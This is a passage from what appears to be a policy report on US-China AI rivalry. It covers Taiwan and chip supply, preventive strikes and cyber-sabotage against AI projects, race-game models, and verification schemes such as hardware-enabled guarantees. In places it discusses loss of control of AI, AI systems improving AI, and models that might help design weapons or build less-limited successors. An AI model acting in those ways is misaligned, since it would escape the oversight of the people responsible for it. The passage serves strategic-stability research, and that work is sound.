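American officials do not treat that date as a forecast. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, describes it in *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) as a deadline for American preparations. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely because of delays in China's military preparations and Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as separatist, wins again, China may consider force.

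The November 2026 local elections gave Beijing mixed signals about that vote. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the DPP made large gains, but the Kuomintang, the opposition party friendlier to Beijing, held on in key cities.

China's military command is in disarray. The Institute for the Study of War reports that purges have affected most of the top leaders since 2023, and that the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, now consists of Xi and one other man. In August 2026 China asked for more reports of corruption in purchasing for its Rocket Force, whose missiles would be essential in an attack on Taiwan. That suggests Xi does not yet fully trust the equipment.

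Admiral Sam Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, nevertheless said on 5 December that China's confidence was growing. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Howard Altman, 2026) quotes him distinguishing a "war of necessity", which he thinks China has always been ready to fight, from a "war of choice", for which it is still preparing. If China's leaders became convinced that American AI would soon put them at Washington's mercy, they might see a war over Taiwan as necessary and fight it with forces they knew were not ready.

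Longer-term trends still give Beijing reasons to wait. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon called China's recent build-up "historic". But Taiwan is also arming. Its legislature has approved about $7.3 billion over six years for drones and other unmanned systems, which would make a later invasion harder.

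War over Taiwan could come before AGI, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Party congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. Many AI companies expect AGI in the same few years, so it could be hard to tell afterwards whether AI had mattered. An invasion soon after a DPP victory would point to China's long-standing motives, while a strike on chip factories soon after an American breakthrough would point to AI.

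### Selling chips, denying them or moving the factories

Thompson would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let TSMC make Huawei's chips again. China would then have more to lose from a war over Taiwan and less reason to fear being left behind. He admits that this would strengthen Chinese AI. He would also tighten the ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, to stop it from becoming self-sufficient.

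This plan's weakness is another commitment problem, because China would have to trust the United States to keep supplying it. Washington has already cut Huawei off once and could do so again, so Beijing has good reason to keep building its own chip industry whatever it is allowed to buy. Di reports that China has already rejected the weakened chips Nvidia designed for it. Thompson replies that Huawei would still choose better chips if it could get them, and that the difference in quality will grow.

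ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* is more sceptical about selling AI chips to China. It argues that Nvidia and its competitor AMD are the only Western companies with a commercial interest in doing so. It also describes the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would apply equipment controls to the whole of China, cover the servicing of machines already there, and press allies to join in. Thompson also wants to close the loopholes on equipment, so the disagreement is over finished chips.

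Denying China chips preserves more of the American lead, but it also gives Beijing more to fear from that lead and less to lose by attacking TSMC. The danger depends on whether China's leaders believe AGI is close. As long as they doubt it, a chip shortage is mainly an economic problem for them. If they came to expect AGI soon, as Silicon Valley does, they could see the shortage as a threat to the Party's survival.

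Moving production out of Taiwan would eventually remove the AI motive for attacking the island, because American companies could do without its factories. Until then, Beijing can see its opportunity shrinking with every new factory in Arizona. Moving production might also weaken Taiwan's protection, since Thompson thinks the Taiwanese government sees TSMC as a way to ensure that the United States defends the island. Adding factories abroad while keeping those in Taiwan busy would reduce this second danger. But factories that TSMC starts now are unlikely to produce chips before 2029, a year after the election that American officials think could lead Beijing to consider force.

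## Sabotage and preventive attack on AI projects

Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would slow American AI only gradually, because existing data centres would keep running. A government that feared a breakthrough within months would have more reason to attack the AI projects themselves, through hacking, covert sabotage or bombing. China could attack an American project, and the United States could attack a Chinese project that was ahead of its own or about to catch up.

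### What would make an attack tempting

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for judging when a state would launch a preventive attack. RAND later published the analysis as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the framework's four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

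The size, speed and durability of the expected shift all matter. A small shift would not leave a state at its rival's mercy. If AGI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the lagging state could hope to catch up. It could also wait out a disadvantage it expected to be temporary. The fourth variable covers excessive demands as well as war. Leaders who expect a stronger rival to make such demands have less to lose by fighting now, even if they don't expect it to invade.

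To illustrate how the variables combine, suppose a state would lose half of everything at stake with a rival if the rival gained a permanent AI monopoly, and that the monopoly is 40% likely without an attack. A limited attack would halve that probability, reducing the state's expected loss by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10% of the stake. If the state would lose 1% of the stake by attacking and another 60% in a general war, attacking is worthwhile only if it has less than a 15% chance of starting that war.

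| Change to the example | Highest risk of general war at which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The attack would remove all risk of a monopoly | 32% |
| Leaders think a general war is 20% likely even if they hold back | 35% |
| The monopoly would last only two years | Attacking never pays |

The last row assumes, as in the earlier bargaining model, that leaders value each year's benefits at 95% of the previous year's. It also assumes that the rival could not gain anything permanent in its two years. Chinese companies are three to nine months behind by current estimates, so to see a preventive attack as worthwhile, Chinese leaders would have to believe that this gap was about to grow or that a few months would be enough for a permanent gain.

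Burdette and Demelash expect the risk to be highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. They still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The conditions are hard to meet, because leaders would also have to believe that they could use force without starting a general war that might ruin them.

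*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives a simpler reason for doubt: policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so an attack could lead to nuclear war. But the paper points out that the United States accepted that risk over missiles in Cuba, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. According to the paper, this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

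### Would the leader or the follower attack?

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If American companies reached AGI first, the greater danger would then be an American attack on a Chinese project that was catching up. Most discussion concerns a Chinese attack on an American project before it succeeds.

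Several things could explain their finding. A government that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, whereas Chinese leaders would be acting on a forecast. AGI might also give the country that has it better ways to attack and to protect itself from retaliation.

The period of American nuclear monopoly only partly supports this finding, because officials discussed preventive war but no president chose it. Attacking China would also be more dangerous than attacking the Soviet Union would have been then, because China has nuclear weapons. If the United States attacked Chinese AI, an action well short of war, such as a cyberattack, would make the most sense.

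### The argument that sabotage keeps the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that the threat of such attacks could be stabilising. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid. They think sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers already live under MAIM.

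MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Under nuclear deterrence, a first strike is pointless because the victim can still retaliate, whereas sabotaging an AI project delays the development that the attacker fears. MAIM keeps the peace only if the threat of sabotage is so convincing that nobody has to carry it out.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the argument into three claims: China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it, China would then use sabotage, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He separates the prediction that this will happen from the recommendation that governments should want it. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the result too dangerous to encourage.

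### Could a rival see the danger in time?

China would need to recognise a dangerous American project before it succeeded. IAPS thinks China probably would, because it has capable spies and American companies probably cannot keep them out. If AI took months or years to go from automating research to superintelligence, China would have time to notice. If the transition were much faster, China might not notice in time, and if it were much slower, the United States might not gain a decisive lead.

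Even spies who learn what a laboratory has built cannot report how superintelligence will affect a nuclear arsenal, because nobody knows. Some Chinese advisers doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might have an accurate picture of American AI and still fail to see the danger.

Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should not want American laboratories to have the strongest possible cybersecurity, since rivals need to be able to monitor their work. Weaker security would also let China steal models. That might reduce its motive for sabotage, because a country that expects to copy its rival's best systems has less reason to destroy them. Delaney counters that China has too few chips to keep up even with the same models.

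### Where is the red line?

Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI development has no equivalent event. IAPS points out that even the obvious candidate, AI taking over AI research, would happen gradually. The United States could keep adding computing power and enlarging its training runs without any single step looking serious enough to justify an attack.

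Evidence from 2026 supports this objection. Even METR, with access to internal data, could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence service would probably find it harder to judge a model's capabilities.

Delaney replies that ambiguity can deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. Delaney also argues that China could start with minor attacks and escalate, which would show Washington where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate.

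The second reply works only if the United States knows who attacked it and why. Karl Mueller, in the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, notes that many possible attacks on AI projects could remain covert. This makes them harder to deter with threats of retaliation, but it also makes them poor warnings, because a company whose training run was secretly sabotaged might blame its own software. China would have to choose between avoiding blame and sending a clear warning.

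### Would sabotage buy enough time?

The United States could respond by moving AI development into hardened underground data centres or dividing it among many sites. IAPS replies that computing power is still very concentrated and that moving it would take money and time, and China might catch up in the meantime. China could also claim to have tampered with American models, and even a false claim might make the US armed forces hesitate to rely on them.

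The American lead in compute makes China's task harder. If that lead is sevenfold, as Dan Wang estimates, China would have to destroy roughly 86% of American capacity to reach parity, even if retaliation damaged no Chinese data centres. China could delay one project that depended on a few large sites without reaching parity. But copies of a finished model could survive elsewhere, and other American companies would continue their own work. Attacks on Iran's nuclear sites had a similar limitation, because they destroyed plants but did not settle whether the programme was over.

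Some of MAIM's critics therefore want to make AI projects harder to attack. RAND researchers quoted by Clark favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI requires very large ones. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making American AI more resilient and preparing to counter hostile uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with resilience, restraint and assurance.

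The central disagreement over MAIM is whether AI projects should stay vulnerable to attack. Supporters want them to, so that nobody dares to race, while critics think vulnerable projects invite attack. Rivals have less hope of stopping a well-protected project by force, but the country that owns it also has less reason to hold back. If governments protected their projects without agreeing limits on them, a rival might conclude that it had to attack before the work was finished.

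### Would the attacked country back down?

China may expect fierce retaliation for strikes on American soil. IAPS points out that AI data centres are closely tied to economic and military power, so Washington might see an attack as more aggressive than Beijing intended. Missile strikes on civilian AI projects would be a radical departure from the cyberattacks already common between the two countries, though such strikes would seem less extraordinary if the two were already fighting over Taiwan.

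Delaney thinks the American public would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A settlement would be easier if China also agreed to limit its own AI. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. American leaders might also refuse to give in for fear of looking weak, or think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing.

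He gives his three claims probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier claims are true. He counts the second as true only if sabotage delays American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen.

| Outcome if the United States seeks superintelligence alone | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
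| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

On these figures, serious Chinese sabotage is 42% likely, and the United States refuses to back down in 40% of those cases. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and the claims are not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. But they show that MAIM could fail after attacks had begun, when failure would be most dangerous.

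*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that authors differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is, and puts Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. Some of the disagreement may come from what people count as conflict. A cyberattack that delayed a training run by six months would confirm Delaney's second claim, but Burdette and Demelash could still be right that war is unlikely.

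### Preparing to stop a Chinese project

In an August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers what the United States might do about a Chinese AGI project. One of his nine recommendations is to run an exercise exploring in what circumstances and how Washington might intervene against such a project. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also calls for a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI, and for better ways to track the inputs and performance of frontier AI. The recommendations do not mention military strikes.

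According to press accounts, Stokes was more explicit at an online event about the report, where he said the United States should start preparing for scenarios that required extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He wanted agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He was calling for the United States to plan for strikes, not recommending them.

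Some coverage did not keep this distinction. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the report itself as suggesting strikes and calls the proposal "widely criticized as reckless", but names no critics. Such entries do not represent the OECD's official views.

A private exercise could be useful if it showed officials how little a strike would achieve, or how quickly it might lead to war. Public discussion of a strike, however, gives Chinese planners more reason to hide and disperse their data centres, because they cannot be sure whether the United States is taking a precaution or planning an attack. The United States would then find Chinese progress harder to judge, and would be more likely to act on a false alarm.

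Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. An attack to prevent a monopoly would have to come no later than the second phase. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together, in which case a plan to act at the last moment could fail because no one could tell when that moment had come.

### Speed, ambiguity and belief

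In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for getting through this uncertain period quickly because of the *security dilemma*. When one state arms to protect itself, others cannot tell whether it means to attack, so they arm too and everyone feels less safe. AI makes this worse because outsiders cannot easily inspect code, data and private computing clusters. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers were deeply unsure of each other.

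Kreps thinks that once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade and to predict how a rival would interpret a military move. She imagines states and companies building separate systems that share some rules for testing and reporting. If both sides saw similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

The forecasts would not help during the approach to AGI, which Kreps considers the most dangerous period. Beijing would also have little reason to trust an American system that predicted American restraint. Kreps accepts that AGI could reinforce false assumptions if governments treated its output as neutral truth.

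Miles Brundage expects speed to create crises. One could be a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before people understand what is happening. Another could be an attack by a state that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. He calls this pre-emptive, though it is mostly preventive as this report uses the terms. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop deterrence theory, hotlines and regular military talks, but he thinks the situation in AI could change within weeks or months.

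Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed fits a short timetable better than a long one.

Whether speed helps depends on how much it raises the yearly risk of war. In an invented example, a slow approach lasts twenty years with a 1% yearly risk, for a total risk of about 18%. A fast approach lasting two years with a 10% yearly risk has a total risk of 19%. Moving ten times as fast would make the world safer only if it raised the yearly risk less than about tenfold. Nobody has good estimates of these risks, so neither Kreps nor Brundage can settle the question this way.

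Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whatever the facts. This is a problem for Kreps's remedy of better information, which calms a leader who has overestimated a rival's progress but could alarm one who has underestimated it.

Clark describes the same problem from the point of view of government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems obviously right, but RAND's analysis implies that leaders who believe it are more likely to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders who don't believe it may be less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Leaders who are kept ignorant might also suddenly come to believe it in the middle of a crisis.

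### RAND's race game

We can use game theory to show which of these fears depend on the payoffs and which come from a failure to coordinate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

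Accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before counting the danger. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game, in which restraint is stable as long as each expects the other to hold back.

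The following invented example uses A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, so the gain from accelerating is 20.

| Choices | Country's payoff if c = 10 | Country's payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With c = 10, a country should always accelerate. With c = 30, it should do whatever its rival does. If it is unsure what the rival will do, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Two governments that both considered a race disastrous could therefore still race, because neither trusted the other enough to hold back.

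A second version has many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. With c = 10 and a 5% chance of AGI per round, mutual restraint holds if it earns a country about 0.5 more per round than accelerating alone would. With a 50% chance, restraint must earn 10 more per round. This condition probably fails today, because companies with better models attract more customers.

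Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, but their formula implies the opposite if c is greater than the gain from racing. With c = 30, restraint holds as long as accelerating alone earns no more than 0.5 extra per round when the chance of AGI is 5%, or 10 extra when it is 50%. So as AGI gets closer, governments that believe it is extremely dangerous should find it easier to cooperate, while those that mainly want to win should find it harder.

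The model treats the countries as equals, although the United States currently leads, and assumes that neither can attack the other. It can explain why they race but not when one of them would use force.

### Models and exercises that include attack

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the basic game each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the incentives worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

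This result gives MAIM mixed support. Rivals have strong reasons to sabotage each other, as MAIM claims, but in the basic game they go through with it and both end up poorer. Repeated play also helps less than in many other games, where patient players cooperate because they fear future punishment. If one side wins the AI race permanently, the loser has no later round in which to punish it.

The paper behind the LessWrong post *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts what superpowers and middle powers would do if they failed to agree on preventing dangerous AI. It assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines the outcome. If the best AI also improves fastest, the leader's advantage can only grow. On those assumptions, a trailing state has little reason to wait. These assumptions leave little room for the possibility that nuclear weapons would still protect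 the trailing state, or that the leader would struggle to turn AGI into usable power.

People playing the role of governments often reach a similar conclusion. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from years of running the Intelligence Rising exercise. Near the end of a game, the organisers frequently saw states that were behind start a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance and values, which undid good work on AI safety. This made the organisers much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

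The organisers also noticed that players representing China tended to prioritise AI safety, so the games that China "won" were often those with the lowest technical risks. The organisers live in Britain and the United States and prefer Western values, but they became more willing to accept a Chinese win, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

These games are weak evidence about how often real governments would attack. Players know the scenario is about an AI race, do not suffer the consequences of a nuclear war, and may take more risks when they know the game is about to end. The games are more useful for showing why a state might attack. A state that was losing started a conflict because it feared permanent domination, even when its rival had taken great care to make its AI safe.

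## How the leading state might reassure the other

If the United States were about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, it could promise to leave China's government and territory alone. China would have less reason to attack if it believed this. But the promise would face an especially severe commitment problem, because China would have to decide whether to trust it before the United States gained the advantage, and could do little if the United States broke it afterwards.

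*Demonstrating Restraint*, by the AI policy researchers L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, examines how Washington might make such a promise believable. The paper assumes only that rivals may fear AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage, not that it can. It identifies two obstacles. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. Leaders and their aims also change, so one president's honest promise is weak evidence of how a successor who finds domination easy would act.

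### What it would cost to break a promise

The simplest method is a public promise, because leaders who broke it would damage their reputation. In an invented example, an aggressive American government values domination at 100. It would keep the promise only if the harm from breaking it were at least 100. If the harm were that large, China would not need to know whether American leaders were aggressive, because even aggressive ones would keep their word. But damage to reputation is unlikely to be that harmful. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a dominant United States would have little to fear from foreign governments.

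Washington could instead spend money now to show that it is serious. Patell and Guest think this would fail, because an aggressive government gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does. In their example, a restrained government would pay up to 40 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 140, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate China later. It could therefore match any payment a restrained government would make. Continuing payments have the same weakness if the government owes them whether or not it keeps its promise.

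A more promising option is for the United States to put up a deposit that it would lose if it broke its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked China. It would be difficult to make the deposit large enough. Dan Wang estimates that the United States has seven times China's computing capacity, so it could lose half its chips and still have three and a half times as much as China. If it were powerful enough, the United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to do this at the same time as it attacked China.

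### Limits on AI, laws and weapons

The United States could also try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI that cannot design new superweapons or that refuses to help use them against other countries. A first step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. But developers cannot yet reliably make models refuse harmful requests. China would also need to know that no secret data centre was running a different model. Even a model that obeyed the rules might invent something useful for both medicine and war, or help build a successor without the same limits.

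Changes to American law would be easier to make. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, tighten its oversight of covert action, or stop the Pentagon from withholding information about secret AI weapons from most members of the relevant committees. The wording would matter, because an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 war powers bill, which never passed, would have missed such a strike because it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

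Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would reassure China only if they made up most of the American arsenal and neither side could trick them. It is easier to build a weapon that detects its location than one that detects whether a war has begun, so they suggest missiles that switch themselves off in a rival's airspace. Such missiles could not retaliate against that rival either, so nuclear powers would probably not accept this limit on their deterrent.

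Another option is a mechanism that automatically cuts power to important American military data centres if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar feature, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival might fake evidence of an American strike to disarm the United States.

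### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

Patell and Guest doubt that these measures would fully reassure a rival convinced that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to gain it, and how the United States would use it.

Suppose China would attack if it thought the risk of American domination was above 30%. If China is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, and 90% sure that the United States would then use it to dominate China, American measures must cut that 90% to 30%. If China sees only a 42% chance that the United States will gain the advantage, the overall risk starts at 38%, and the measures need only cut the 90% to about 71%. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would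 not have to last forever.

This suggests that the United States should start early, since rapid AI progress could remove China's doubts about whether a decisive advantage is possible. Many Chinese policy advisers were still sceptical about AGI in 2025. But starting early is also risky, because new rules for secret AI weapons would be a sign that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the sign would be fairly weak evidence of a decisive advantage, and that the benefits probably outweigh the risk.

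### Chips that both sides could trust

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* would let one country check some of what another does with its AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that could prove what the chip had been used for or block uses that broke agreed rules.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how rivals could trust the same device. They could design it together and justify every choice, which would make hidden weaknesses harder to insert. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each side could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor. The paper suggests that this duplication might raise the extra cost from about 5% of a chip's price to 10%.

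Inspectors would also take apart and test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be over 99%. But a spy might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, and sampling would almost certainly miss it. The scheme therefore also needs close supervision of factories, a register of older chips that lack the guarantees, and intelligence agencies looking for cheats. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

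Governments would have to decide what the chips should guarantee. A guarantee of the overall balance of power would require the United States to give up much of its lead. A guarantee that protected only nuclear deterrents would let American companies keep their economic gains, so it would be easier for Washington to accept. But it would be hard to enforce, because the same software that finds trucks in satellite images for a delivery company could help target missile launchers. It also might not satisfy the Chinese Communist Party, which could fear losing power through economic pressure or foreign influence even if its missiles were safe.

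### Resilience as a substitute for trust

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes "Resilient Equilibrium", a strategy that needs less trust. It is an alternative to MAIM, which relies on threats to sabotage a rival's AI. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its data centres and the rest of society harder to disrupt.

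Resilience is the most important part of reassurance. Mazarr points out that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other, and he wants both countries to be similarly confident that a sudden AI breakthrough would not leave them helpless. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce real advantages. If he is right, there would be no single moment when attacking looked worthwhile.

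He accepts that a sudden threshold would change this. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which leaves governments less time to adapt but does not show that such a threshold is coming. The strategy would also work better if China were confident of keeping up, but the United States is using export controls to try to hold it back.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy rests on a similar idea. They want the United States to be able to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, and they draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The lagging country could adopt the same approach without waiting for the leader to become trustworthy. China's dispersed mobile missiles already give it some of this protection. However, some tools for countering a rival's AI could also be used to attack it.

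In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains why governments cannot simply combine every form of reassurance. Leaving data centres exposed might reassure a rival but also invite attack, and sharing technology might reduce suspicion but make the rival stronger. Backup systems and better ways to identify attackers have fewer drawbacks, though companies may resist paying for the backups. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it, but admits that this is difficult because AI companies attract investment by making such claims.

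### Why ordinary arms control suits AI badly

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look almost the same and both are part of a huge range of other systems. Inspectors who visit a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. To check an AI system, they might need to see its algorithms, training data and uses, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. An AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would therefore ask governments to reveal far more than nuclear inspections do.

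Vaynman and Volpe would instead try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They point out that early long-range missiles and space rockets were deployed in similar ways. Governments later put missiles in hardened silos to protect them, while civilian agencies kept their rockets above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, though nobody had made these choices for the sake of arms control.

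One proposal is for leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" with common rules for weapons that use AI. Military systems might need digital watermarks, separate chips and networks, or a record of how they reached their decisions. Members would audit each other and deny military AI to countries that refused the rules. Companies might join for access to government contracts. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it could have lost $600 million a year if it were shut out of regulated markets.

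A state could still cheat by building a secret system without the watermark, which identifies only the systems that follow the rules. Vaynman and Volpe accept that a cartel is possible only if cheats could hide an advantage only briefly and gain little from it. They also assume that reaching AGI first would not let a state eliminate its rivals, that the major powers will reach AI milestones at nearly the same time, and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. Companies now keep some of their best models for internal use, which weakens the last assumption. The cartel could calm a close rivalry, but it would probably fail if one state had a large, secret lead, which is the situation governments fear most.

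### The case for a large democratic lead

Some people think the United States should seek safety in a commanding lead. Aschenbrenner, for example, favoured a lead of two years over one of two months. Similarly, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

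From this point of view, most forms of reassurance are risky for the United States. Inspections could reveal the methods that keep American companies ahead, and limits on what AI can do might block useful research. Chips held abroad would be under another government's control. China might also accept these concessions and keep racing, or use the threat of war to demand more.

Patell and Guest reply that restraint would benefit the United States itself, because a preventive war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. It would only have to give up the ability to destroy China. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

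The two positions are partly compatible. A large lead would give the United States more time and resources for safety, and the United States could give up the ability to disarm China while keeping most of its economic advantage. But unless it guaranteed this, a large lead would also give China more to fear. Advocates of a democratic lead often assume that others will trust democracies with overwhelming power. Chinese leaders need not trust them, and an American election could replace the people who made the guarantee.

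### Slowing the shift

If the leading state cannot make its promises believable, it could still make the shift in power less abrupt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that American companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Suppose such models now arrive every six months. A 75-day wait that delayed the whole cycle would slow progress by about 29%. If China's chance of winning a war would otherwise fall by 3.3 percentage points a year, and that decline slowed in proportion, the chance would fall by 2.3 points a year, which is below the threshold of about 2.6 in the earlier bargaining example. The real effect would be smaller, because companies could keep working with their older models during the wait.

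Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. A law covering every American company would do more, and outside evaluators inside the laboratories could provide evidence that companies were obeying it. But China would have to trust those evaluators, and the United States would lose part of its lead if Chinese companies did not slow down too.

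### What the two governments did in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Fudan University (2026) described the May meeting as bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, described the promise of the new channels for talks as uncertain. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of the offer to discuss AI and thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race.

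Officials from the two countries discussed AI shortly before the Washington summit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. The summit produced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The Trump administration uses that phrase for AI in general, so the wording does not mean the two sides have agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

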